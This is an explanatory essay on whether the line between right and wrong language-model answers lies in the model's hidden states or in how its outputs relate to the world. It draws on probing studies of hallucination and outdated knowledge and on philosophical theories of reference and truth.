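# Is the difference between right and wrong answers inside a language model, or only in its relation to the world and its observers?

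## What the question asks, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then produces answers and summaries one small piece at a time. The same procedure produces both true and false sentences. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the difference between them lies in something inside the program or only in how the finished text compares with the world.

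*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports two answers that show the difficulty. Both came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model correctly answered "Basketball". When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. The wrong answer sounds, if anything, more confident than the right one, because it introduces the title as "one notable paper".

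Researchers usually call an output of the second kind a hallucination, meaning one that is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, university and year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

### From a prompt to a word

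Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced a short answer. The prompt, the text a user supplies, was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position. How the layers change the numbers depends on the model's weights, often billions of values that are set during training and stay fixed while the model produces its answer. Neither Texas nor Austin appears in the prompt, so the model has to supply both from its weights. Information stored in the weights during training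 is called parametric knowledge.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main subject of *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A prompt of ten tokens therefore produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, before the first word of the answer appears. Researchers often concentrate on the last token because attention in these models draws on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position can contain information from the whole prompt.

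In the Dallas example, these numbers can be interpreted as a series of steps. Lindsey and colleagues built a more legible approximation of the model out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that a person can label by looking at the texts in which they occur. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". There was also a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. To check that the original model worked this way too, the team suppressed its Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

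At the end of the stack, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. This is the next-token distribution. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the vocabulary holds only two tokens, "Austin" with a score of 4 and "Houston" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, Austin has a probability of 0.88 and Houston 0.12. At 0.5 the figures are 0.98 and 0.02. At a temperature of zero the program simply takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. At any higher setting it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, a step known as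 sampling. It then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until it reaches a token that marks the end of the answer.

Sampling complicates the search for an internal difference between right and wrong answers. In the invented example, about one user in eight receives "Houston" at a temperature of 1, and the hidden states that led up to that word are identical to those that led up to "Austin". These states may show that either word could be drawn, but not which one was. Real models also give varying answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew the date. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

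In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) describe the route from question to answer as a chain of relations between sets. Pairing a prompt with a fixed set of weights is a function, because it has a single result. Producing the output is not a function, because sampling can give several outputs for the same prompt. The last step, interpretation, takes place outside the model. A user reads the string of tokens as a proposition, which Floridi and colleagues treat as the set of possible worlds in which it holds. The word "Basketball" is neither true nor false on its own, but as a reply to the question about Jordan it expresses a true claim. At this stage, an output is correct if what it expresses is true, which depends on what its words mean and how things are.

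### Reading hidden states with a probe

Hidden states are not annotated with what they represent, so researchers usually train a probe to find out whether anything in them varies with correctness. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as true or false, from a hidden state. Researchers run many statements through the model, record the hidden state for each, and attach the labels. They then fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest.

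The probe that Poulis and colleagues used is linear. It subtracts the average hidden state of the training set, multiplies each remaining number by a coefficient, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

*p*(true) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Here *h* is the hidden state after the subtraction and *w* is the list of coefficients. For example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096, and *w* is (2, −1). A statement with the hidden state (1, 0.5) has a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the probe classes it as true. A statement with the hidden state (−0.5, 1) has a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12, so the probe classes it as false. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

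Researchers commonly grade probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that incorrect answers nearly always score higher than correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that an answer with a score of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of being right.

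The labels come from outside the hidden states. Poulis and colleagues count a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true if it agrees with the label in their dataset. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The observer is the person or system that makes the comparison, and it can mislabel. If its errors follow a pattern, a probe can learn that pattern along with the truth, and we can't detect this by measuring the probe's AUROC on labels from the same observer.

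Studies also differ in whether the probe predicts the truth of a finished statement that the model reads or the correctness of an answer that the model writes. Poulis and colleagues study statements that the model reads, and treat research on a model's own outputs as separate. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

### Correct, faithful and consistent answers

An answer can have other merits that are easy to mistake for correctness, such as faithfulness to a supplied text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a school essay that gives Houston as the capital of Texas. A summary that repeats this claim is faithful but incorrect, and changing the capital to Austin would get the fact right but misreport the essay.

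Definitions of hallucination differ on this point. Kalai and colleagues follow earlier surveys in separating intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Floridi and colleagues compare the output with the propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable content, and count anything beyond those as a hallucination. Their test is whether a claim is warranted, so a lucky guess can be true and still count as a hallucination, while a false claim does not count if the idealised person could also have drawn it from that content. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about what counts as truth in each task. They propose a unified definition, under which a model hallucinates when its internal model of a world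 is inaccurate and the inaccuracy shows in its output.

A language model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Tan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and drew 15 further answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. When all 15 meant the same as the first, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. On a set of science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Methods that treat agreement between answers as a sign of truth cannot detect self-consistent errors. One widely used method draws several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46, slightly worse than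 guessing, when they were self-consistent.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact scored chatbot answers for factuality, timeliness and consistency as separate criteria, along with transparency and civic responsibility. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a change of policy. A chatbot that repeats last year's rule every day is consistent, but its answer stopped being correct when the rule changed.

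### What a thermometer indicates, and what makes it right

Whether the difference between right and wrong answers is inside the model is really three questions. The first is what makes an answer right. Philosophers call whatever makes a sentence true its truth-maker. The second is whether any internal state varies with correctness well enough to predict it. Such a state is an indicator, whatever the state is about. The third is whether any internal state is about whether something is true, in a way that could be mistaken. Such a state would be a representation of correctness.

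A household thermometer that reads 21 degrees shows how the answers can differ. The height of the liquid indicates the temperature because the two rise and fall together, but the room's temperature, not the liquid, makes the reading right. A thermometer stuck at 21 is also right whenever the room happens to be at 21 degrees, even though its reading doesn't indicate the temperature.

The height of the liquid is not about its own accuracy either. Suppose an electronic thermometer drifts as its battery runs down, and has a low-battery light. The light predicts wrong readings, so it is an indicator of correctness, but it is about the battery. A designer could add a second sensor and a lamp that comes on when the two sensors disagree. The lamp's function would be to signal that the displayed reading is wrong, which makes it much closer to a representation of correctness. It can also be mistaken,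 for instance when the display is accurate and the second sensor is faulty.

The same separation is possible in language models. Suppose some hidden state varied with how famous a person is. It would probably predict correct answers about people, since training text contains more about famous people. A probe that read this state could reach a high AUROC, but the state would still be about fame. Michael Jordan's career makes "Basketball" the right answer, and no result of this kind would bear on that.

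Views about where the difference lies fall into three broad groups. On the internal view, which Poulis and colleagues take from earlier work and then test, models encode the truth of statements along a direction in their hidden states. On the observer view, the model does the same thing every time, and people sort the results into right and wrong. Karpathy, the researcher from the opening example, wrote in a post that Willison (2023) reproduced that hallucination is in a sense all that language models do, and that people use the word only when the result is factually wrong. *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, a 2025 United Nations University article, likewise treats a hallucination as a prediction error that arises from the ordinary choice of plausible words. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further, holding that language models, strictly speaking, cannot "make mistakes" at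 all. On the relational view, truth is a relation between a claim and the world that internal states may track more or less well. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) distinguishes truth from the ways a system can come to track it, such as testimony, perception and measurement.

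## Why the same computation can be right in one world and wrong in another

The main argument for the relational view starts from answers that become wrong because the world changes, without any change inside the model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, was trained on data up to about September 2022, when Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked it who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It answered "Wolf", but Josh Shapiro had taken over by then. They asked each of six models 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, and checked the answers against dated records in Wikidata, a public database. In 165 of its answers, Llama-2 named someone who held the post at the training cutoff but had since left it.

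### One model, two histories

If a model has fixed weights and uses greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, the prompt "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" produces the same output on every run. The hidden states are also the same, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If the output is "Tom Wolf", it is true in September 2022 and false once Josh Shapiro takes office. An internal state therefore cannot be what made the answer right in 2022, because the same internal states are present when the answer is wrong.

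In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the raid. ChatGPT replied in part that Maduro "has not been captured", which would have been true a week earlier. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the attack, because this time it searched the web. This is consistent with the argument, because search results become part of the text that the model processes and so change its hidden states.

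"Tom Wolf is the governor" arguably makes one claim in 2022 and another in 2024, in which case no single claim has gone from true to false. Putting a date in the question removes this problem. *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (Lawless, 2026) reports that Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as British prime minister on 20 July 2026. Suppose that a model whose training text ends in 2025 is asked "Who is the British prime minister on the evening of 20 July 2026?" and answers "Keir Starmer". That answer is false, but it would be true in a history that matches ours until the end of 2025 and in which Starmer never resigns. The training text is the same in both histories, so the model's weights, hidden states and answer can be the same too.

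The argument can also be written formally. Let *s* be all the hidden states of a run, *o* the output, and *c* its correctness, which is 1 if the output is true and 0 if it is false. Then

*s* = *g*(weights, prompt), *o* = *d*(*s*), *c* = *C*(*o*, world).

Here *g* is the model's computation and *d* is the decoding step. If the operator uses sampling, *d* also depends on the random numbers, which we can hold fixed as well. Suppose some function *f* of the internal state *s* gave the right verdict in every possible world, so that *f*(*s*) = *c*. Then *f*(*s*) would have to equal 0 in the world where Starmer resigns, since *c* is 0 there, and 1 in the world where he stays, since *c* is 1 there. But *s* is the same in both worlds, and a function cannot give two values for the same input, so no such *f* exists, however complicated.

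The proof assumes that the output expresses a contingent claim, meaning one that is true in some possible worlds and false in others. It also assumes that a world where the claim is true and a world where it is false can lead to the same weights and prompt. Claims about events after training easily meet this second condition, but it is harder to meet for older facts. If Paris were not the capital of France, books and websites would be different, and training on them would produce different weights. The condition requires a world in which the fact differs but the text does not, such as one in which every surviving chronicle gives the wrong year for a medieval battle. Such worlds are possible, so the conclusion holds for old facts too, but they are much more remote than a world in which a politician does not resign.

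*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* uses the same structure. It defines a truth function that takes an input, a claim, a reference world and a rule for settling conflicts between sources, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". For open questions, the reference world is usually something like a dated copy of Wikipedia, and the function measures consistency with that copy. The function therefore formalises the observer's label, which is supposed to match *C*. When a new person takes office, *C* changes the same day, but the label doesn't change until somebody updates the copy.

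Conversely, models with different internals can print the same true sentence. Elbadry and colleagues gave each model a prompt that it answered correctly and a second prompt that differed only in the year, which made a different name the right answer. They copied one hidden state at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the first answer's lead over the second this restored. In Llama-2, copying the hidden state at the name of the country, team or company restored the lead completely. In Llama-3.1, copying at that position restored about 1 per cent of it, while copying at the last token restored 97 per cent. Both models answered correctly, but information about the year reached the answer by different paths.

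### Why a probe can still work

So no internal state makes a contingent answer right, though internal states may still be useful indicators of whether it is right. A probe only has to predict correctness well on the questions people ask in this world, whereas the function *f* had to match correctness in every possible world.

In their study of outdated knowledge, Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe on models' hidden states to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. On facts outside the probe's training set, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. The hidden states cannot contain information about events that took place after the model was trained. That information came from the probe's labels, which the team drew from a copy of Wikidata dated April 2026. The hidden states only had to contain clues about which facts were likely to change.

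A forecaster with no access to the model can find some of those clues too. The team also calculated a score from how often each post had changed hands before the cutoff:

score = 1 − exp(−*ρ* × *t*),

where *ρ* is the number of changes per year and *t* is the number of years between the cutoff and the date in the question. A post that changed hands every four years has a *ρ* of 0.25, so two years after the cutoff its score is 0.39. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this calculation had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe had 0.91. The hidden states evidently contained more than the past rate of change, but the probe was still making a forecast. If it flagged "Keir Starmer" as outdated, it would flag it in the imagined history as well, and there it would be mistaken.

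Methods that look for uncertainty or incorrect answers did much worse at separating changed facts from unchanged ones, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. The argument gives some reason to expect this, since a model can repeat an outdated name just as confidently as a current one.

*D-Score* (2026) introduces an ideal probe that has access to everything inside the model during a run and assigns each claim a probability of being true. Nobody can build it, but it helps separate errors that leave some internal trace from errors that the model has no information to recognise. The probe is calibrated, so 70 per cent of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true. But if it gave "Keir Starmer" a score of 0.7, it would give the same score whether or not Starmer had resigned, because the computation inside the model would be the same.

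Real probes may also depend on coincidences in the test questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a test that mixes easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the training cutoff. Almost all the correct answers are about old facts, so a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. It would lose this advantage on obscure questions about earlier years.

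### Sums, prompts and claims about the model

The argument works only for claims that could have been false, so it does not apply to arithmetic. If a model prints "17 + 25 = 42", no change in the world, such as an election, could make the answer wrong. For arithmetic, then, some function of the model's internal state does equal correctness in every world, because the hidden states determine the output and a calculator could check it.

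The existence of such a function does not mean that the model computes it or that a linear probe could find it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a mathematical statement true, but the model's hidden states are not a plausible candidate, because 17 plus 25 would be 42 even if nobody had ever built a language model. If the model had printed 41, it would have been wrong. Whether the output is correct also depends on how a reader interprets the characters. In base 8, which has no digits above 7, 17 + 25 is 44, so an answer of 42 would be wrong.

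Claims about the prompt are difficult for a different reason, which is that the model processes the very text that makes them true or false. Suppose a user pastes in a news article and the model prints "The article mentions Houston". Once the prompt is fixed, events elsewhere cannot change whether this sentence is true. The article can even be recovered from the hidden states, because the lists of numbers that enter the first layer identify its tokens one by one. But the sentence is still right because it matches the article, and it would be wrong if the article mentioned only Dallas.

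An answer can be correct without being faithful to its prompt. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the prompt, so two observers can reach opposite verdicts on the same run if one checks the answer against the world and the other checks it against the prompt.

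Claims about the model itself are the hardest cases for the slogan that correctness lies outside the model. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prints "I have 32 layers", the fact that makes the sentence true is inside the model, so the slogan is false here. Correctness is still a relation between the sentence and what it describes, and the same sentence would be false if a model with 80 layers printed it. Having 32 layers also need not be what led Llama to print the sentence. The appendix to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2026), a philosophical essay, reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT attributes its accounts of how it works to published documents, not to any inspection of its hidden states. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT's explanation is also generated text. But a model can certainly learn a fact about its own design the same way it learns the capital of Texas.

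An output can even be about itself. "This answer has five words" is true, and its own words make it true. "This answer is false" is a version of the liar paradox, because if it is true it is false, and if it is false it is true. *C* has no stable value for this sentence, and inspecting the hidden states would not supply one.

### What the words refer to

What the words "Tom Wolf" mean in a model's output may also depend on facts outside the model. So far we have assumed that they name a particular politician.

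In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H<sub>2</sub>O but XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same. Before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and sensations when they heard the word "water". Putnam argued that the word still referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet used it for the kind of liquid around them. So what a speaker's words refer to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what is in their head.

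Now suppose that engineers on each planet train a language model on everything written there before 1750, and that the two sets of texts are identical letter for letter. The two models have the same weights. Both get a question about the same sealed jar of H<sub>2</sub>O, and both print "The jar contains water". The sentence is true on Earth and false on Twin Earth. In the Starmer example, the two worlds differed in who was in office. Here the contents of the jar are the same, and the answers differ in truth because the word "water" has a different history on each planet. We can add this to the formula by writing *c* = *C*(*I*(*o*, community), world), where *I* gives the claim that the output *o* expresses in a community's language.

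This example assumes that a model's words refer to something. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, doubt that models can learn meaning from text alone. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* recounts their thought experiment about a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus may come to use the word "coconut" exactly as they do, but it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the word means. If the same doubt extends to reference, a model's output is neither true nor false until a reader gives it a meaning. Koch compares such a model to a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher".

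The usual reply draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers through a chain of use. Somebody names a person or thing, and others pick up the name from one another. People later in the chain can use the name to refer to the same thing even if they know very little about it or have their facts wrong. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb is still referring to Einstein. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models. If a model counts as part of the community whose writing it was trained on, its words could refer to the same things as theirs, so it could refer to coconuts without ever having had contact with one.

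Kripke's account also requires speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, but argues that their design serves the same function as this intention because it makes them keep using words as the training text does. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this argument. It holds that training uses sentences only as data about word order, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. The essay grounds reference in the designers' purposes. A thermostat can display a truth about the temperature without intending anything, because its makers built it to display the temperature. The essay also accepts that a duplicate of a language model that arose by accident, with no training on human writing, would not be stating truths, even though its hidden states could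 be identical to those of the real model.

Other philosophers place more of the meaning inside the system. Millière and Buckner discuss the view that a word gets its meaning from its role in a network of related concepts, which a model could learn from text. This view works well for words such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", which have no clear referent in the world. It is less convincing for "water", because the two models trained on the writings of 1750 would have the same network, but the word would refer to a different liquid in each if Putnam is right.

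The debate is unsettled, but the conclusion about contingent answers does not depend on how it is resolved. If Bender and Koller are right, readers supply the meaning of an answer, but they do not decide whether it is true. Once a reader takes "Tom Wolf" to name a politician, whether the answer is correct depends on who holds office in Pennsylvania.

### Is all output hallucination?

Karpathy's remark that hallucination is all language models do has become a popular argument. Language models produce every output by the same mechanism, next-token prediction. Some of these outputs are hallucinations, so, according to the argument, all of them are, and the true ones just happen to match reality.

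The same weights and the same kind of computation produced "Basketball" and the false claim about Karpathy's paper, but one kind of process can run differently on different occasions. A photocopier makes clean and smudged copies by the same process, and an engineer may still find a difference between the runs, such as dirt on the glass. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy. People infer from how a model is trained that it only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. They overlook later training for other purposes, and they mistake the training objective for a full description of how the model works.

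Experiments therefore have to determine whether right and wrong answers involve different runs, and early results are mixed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that some hallucinations follow much the same internal process as correct recall, while others, in which the output is detached from the input, do not. The outdated answer about Pennsylvania is the extreme case, because the true answer and the false one can come from exactly the same run.

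True answers also depend on the facts in a way that lucky guesses don't. Llama-2 correctly answered that Mark Carney headed the Bank of England in 2014 because he had the job, people wrote about it, and their writing ended up in the training data. The slogan that every output is a hallucination is a fair warning that fluent text isn't guaranteed to be true, but as an argument it mostly changes the vocabulary, since we would still need another word for the false outputs.

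### The comparison with perception

Philosophers of perception have a similar dispute about human hallucination. Suppose you see a lemon on a table. On another occasion, a drug gives you an experience you cannot tell apart from the first, although there is no lemon. On a common-factor view, the two experiences are the same kind of mental state, and they differ in whether a lemon causes them in the right way. The main support for this view is that the same brain activity could occur in both cases.

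Disjunctivists deny that the two experiences are of the same basic kind. In their view, seeing a lemon is a relation between you and the lemon. The lemon is part of the experience, so the experience could not have occurred without it. They are called disjunctivists because they say that when you seem to see a lemon, you can conclude that either you see one or it merely seems to you that you do, though you may not be able to tell which.

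The fixed-model argument resembles the common-factor view. The hidden states are the common factor, and the world makes the difference between a true answer and a false one. A disjunctivist about language models could reply that recalling a fact and fabricating one are different kinds of event, because recall includes a connection to the fact. But disjunctivists about perception can accept that the brain is in the same state during perception and hallucination, and a disjunctivist about language models could likewise accept that the hidden states are the same in recall and fabrication. The reply therefore doesn't show that the difference is internal, because it classifies runs by a relation to the world that no probe can measure directly.

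The parallel is imperfect, partly because disjunctivism is a theory of conscious experience, and the argument about language models does not require them to have any. Also, when you see a lemon, it is in front of you and acting on your eyes, whereas a model without sensors or search has only what people have written, so even its best answers are closer to repeating testimony than to seeing. Finally, philosophers can stipulate that the person having the two experiences cannot tell them apart. For a language model, it is unclear who would have to be unable to tell the difference, and a researcher with a probe may be able to distinguish runs that lead to equally confident text.

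The word "hallucination" also means different things in the study of perception and in work on language models. In perception, it means that you are not in contact with an object, whether or not your belief is true. You could hallucinate a lemon on a table where there happens to be one. Most definitions for language models require the output to be false or unsupported. Outdated answers fit the perceptual categories poorly. The outdated answer "Tom Wolf" is more like the light of a star that has since burned out than like a hallucinated lemon, because it has a real connection to something that was once there.

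## What theories of truth say about where the difference lies

The changing-world argument relies on the assumption that whether an answer is correct depends on how things are. Philosophers have defended several accounts of truth, and on one of them the difference between a right and a wrong answer could lie inside the model.

Suppose two users ask the same model for the capital of Australia and, because of sampling, one receives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the other "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The theories differ on why the first sentence is true and the second is false.

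### A match with the facts

According to the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it corresponds to the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) traces the modern version to G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, who adopted it around 1910. In the form philosophers usually discuss today, a fact consists of things and their properties, and a true proposition has the same parts in the same arrangement. The proposition that Canberra is Australia's capital is true because it combines Canberra with the property of being Australia's capital, and there is a fact that combines them too. The proposition that Sydney is the capital is false because, although Sydney and the property both exist, no fact combines them.

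On this theory, the difference is a relation between the model's output and Australia. Floridi and colleagues adopt the theory in their account of how a prompt leads to a claim, where they treat the world as the truth-maker for outputs such as "Paris is the capital of France". They say in a footnote that they assume correspondence for simplicity, and that Floridi has defended a different account elsewhere.

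A truth-maker is usually defined as something whose existence guarantees that a claim is true. Many correspondence theorists say that the truth-maker for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is the fact that Canberra is the capital, rather than the city itself, because the city could exist without being the capital. In 1926, Canberra already existed, but the Australian parliament still sat in Melbourne.

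Critics find facts of this kind suspicious. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is also true, and it is unclear whether the world contains a negative fact to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* points out that if each truth has its own fact, a pool table is involved in countless facts, including that it holds fewer than 1,006,455 balls and that no pink elephants are on it. The critics suspect that "fact" just means "whatever a true proposition corresponds to", in which case the theory explains nothing.

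One reply is to explain truth without appealing to facts. The name "Canberra" refers to a city, the phrase "is the capital of Australia" applies to some things and not to others, and the sentence is true if the phrase applies to the city. This needs an account of how names come to refer to things, which for language models is the subject of the dispute about Kripke's chains of use. Both versions of the theory still give the same result for the two sentences, and in both the difference lies in the relation between what the words pick out and how Australia is governed.

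### Coherence, and whose beliefs count

Coherence theorists place the difference in relations among propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, they hold that a proposition is true exactly when it coheres with a certain set of other propositions, usually a set that somebody believes.

Coherence has to be more than consistency, because two propositions that can't both be true can each be consistent with the same set. For example, if the set contains only "Australia has exactly one capital" and "Melbourne is not the capital", then "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" are each consistent with it. Coherence theorists therefore require more, such as that the set entails the proposition, or that the proposition and the beliefs in the set help explain each other. A fuller set would include the beliefs that the federal parliament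 meets in Canberra and that the constitution requires the seat of government to be at least 100 miles from Sydney. These beliefs fit the claim about Canberra but conflict with the one about Sydney.

One motive for the coherence theory is that nobody can compare their beliefs directly with reality. When you check a claim about Australia, you compare it with other things you believe, including beliefs about what you have just seen or read. This seems even more true of a model that has only ever processed text. But the argument is about how we find out what is true. A claim can correspond to reality even if nobody can confirm it, and coherence can be a good but fallible test of truth without being what makes a claim true.

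In a coherence theory, the location of the difference depends on whose beliefs make up the set. Some coherence theorists choose the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people now believe. Others choose what people like us would believe once inquiry had gone as far as it could, or what an omniscient being would believe. A coherence theorist could also choose the model's own beliefs, assuming it has any, which would put the difference inside the model. Two models with the same weights would then have the same beliefs, so the same answers would be right for both, whatever had happened in Australia, and the changing-world argument would fail. A researcher could in principle establish that "Canberra" is correct by studying the weights alone.

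Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and expect that the model would come to believe the new sentence. Someone could likewise edit every passage about parliament and the constitution to make Sydney the capital. The resulting model's beliefs would be consistent with one another, so on a coherence theory its claim that Sydney is the capital would be true, which few people would accept. We could say instead that the claim is "true for that model", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if this makes sense at all, it can only mean that the model believes the claim. Whether an answer fits the model's other beliefs is worth knowing, but it is different from whether the answer is correct.

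Russell raised the general form of this objection in 1907. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, quote his example, "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". Stubbs was a respectable clergyman who was never hanged, but the sentence could still belong to a coherent set of false propositions. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell wrote that even an elaborate, consistent fairy tale is different from truth.

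Coherence theorists reply that the set has to be one that people believe, and nobody believes the propositions that would support the story about Stubbs. This is a fair answer to Russell, but it works much less well if the believer can be a language model. People can train a model on the edited story about Sydney without believing it themselves, so if training gives models beliefs, anyone with enough computers could create a believed set of their choosing.

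The philosopher Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe a particular set of propositions. If the answer is a plain fact about the believers, then at least one truth seems to depend on a fact. If the answer is that people believe that they believe the set, the same question comes up again. Defenders reply that there can be a fact about what people believe even if that fact doesn't make any proposition true. They add that the correspondence theory also has a harmless regress, because "this claim corresponds to a fact" must itself correspond to a fact.

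Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that Russell in effect invented the coherence theory in order to refute it, and that the British philosophers he attacked thought of truth as identity with reality. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* also claims that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the theory. But it has had real defenders more recently. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) proposes that programs can now put a coherence theory of truth into practice by using language models to work out which propositions fit together. It also suggests fixing some conclusively established propositions in advance, to anchor the system in correspondence. With "the federal parliament meets in Canberra" fixed, such a program could reject Sydney as Australia's capital. These fixed propositions come from outside the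 system and keep it from settling on a set of propositions that is equally coherent but false.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that training optimises transformers, the type of network behind language models, for coherence rather than truth. "Coherence" here means fit with the statistical patterns of the training text, not membership in a system of beliefs. Truth is a relation to the world, and the paper concludes that nothing in the training objective even permits a model to track it. The distinction is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Text depends partly on facts about the world, so a model may learn some of those facts by learning to fit the text, just as a student who cares only about pleasing the examiner may still learn which city is the capital.

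### What inquiry would settle on

The American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and William James connected truth with investigation and practice. Philosophers usually sum up Peirce's view in the slogan that truth is the end of inquiry. On this view, a true belief is one that would remain settled however long people went on investigating. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" passes this test, since anyone who doubted it could read the laws or watch parliament sit. Someone who thought the capital was Sydney might keep that belief for years, but would eventually have to give it up.

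In Peirce's version, the difference lies in how an idealised investigation would turn out, not inside the model or in whoever checks its answer today. If a careless fact-checker marks "Sydney" as correct, further inquiry would overturn the verdict.

James is associated with the slogan that truth is what is satisfactory to believe. Read crudely, this makes truth depend on the person. Suppose a pub quiz's answer sheet mistakenly gives Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. A contestant who gets "Sydney" from a chatbot wins the point, but it would be odd to conclude that the chatbot was right. James's defence was that true beliefs are guaranteed not to conflict with later experience. The belief that Sydney is the capital would conflict with experience if the contestant went there to see parliament.

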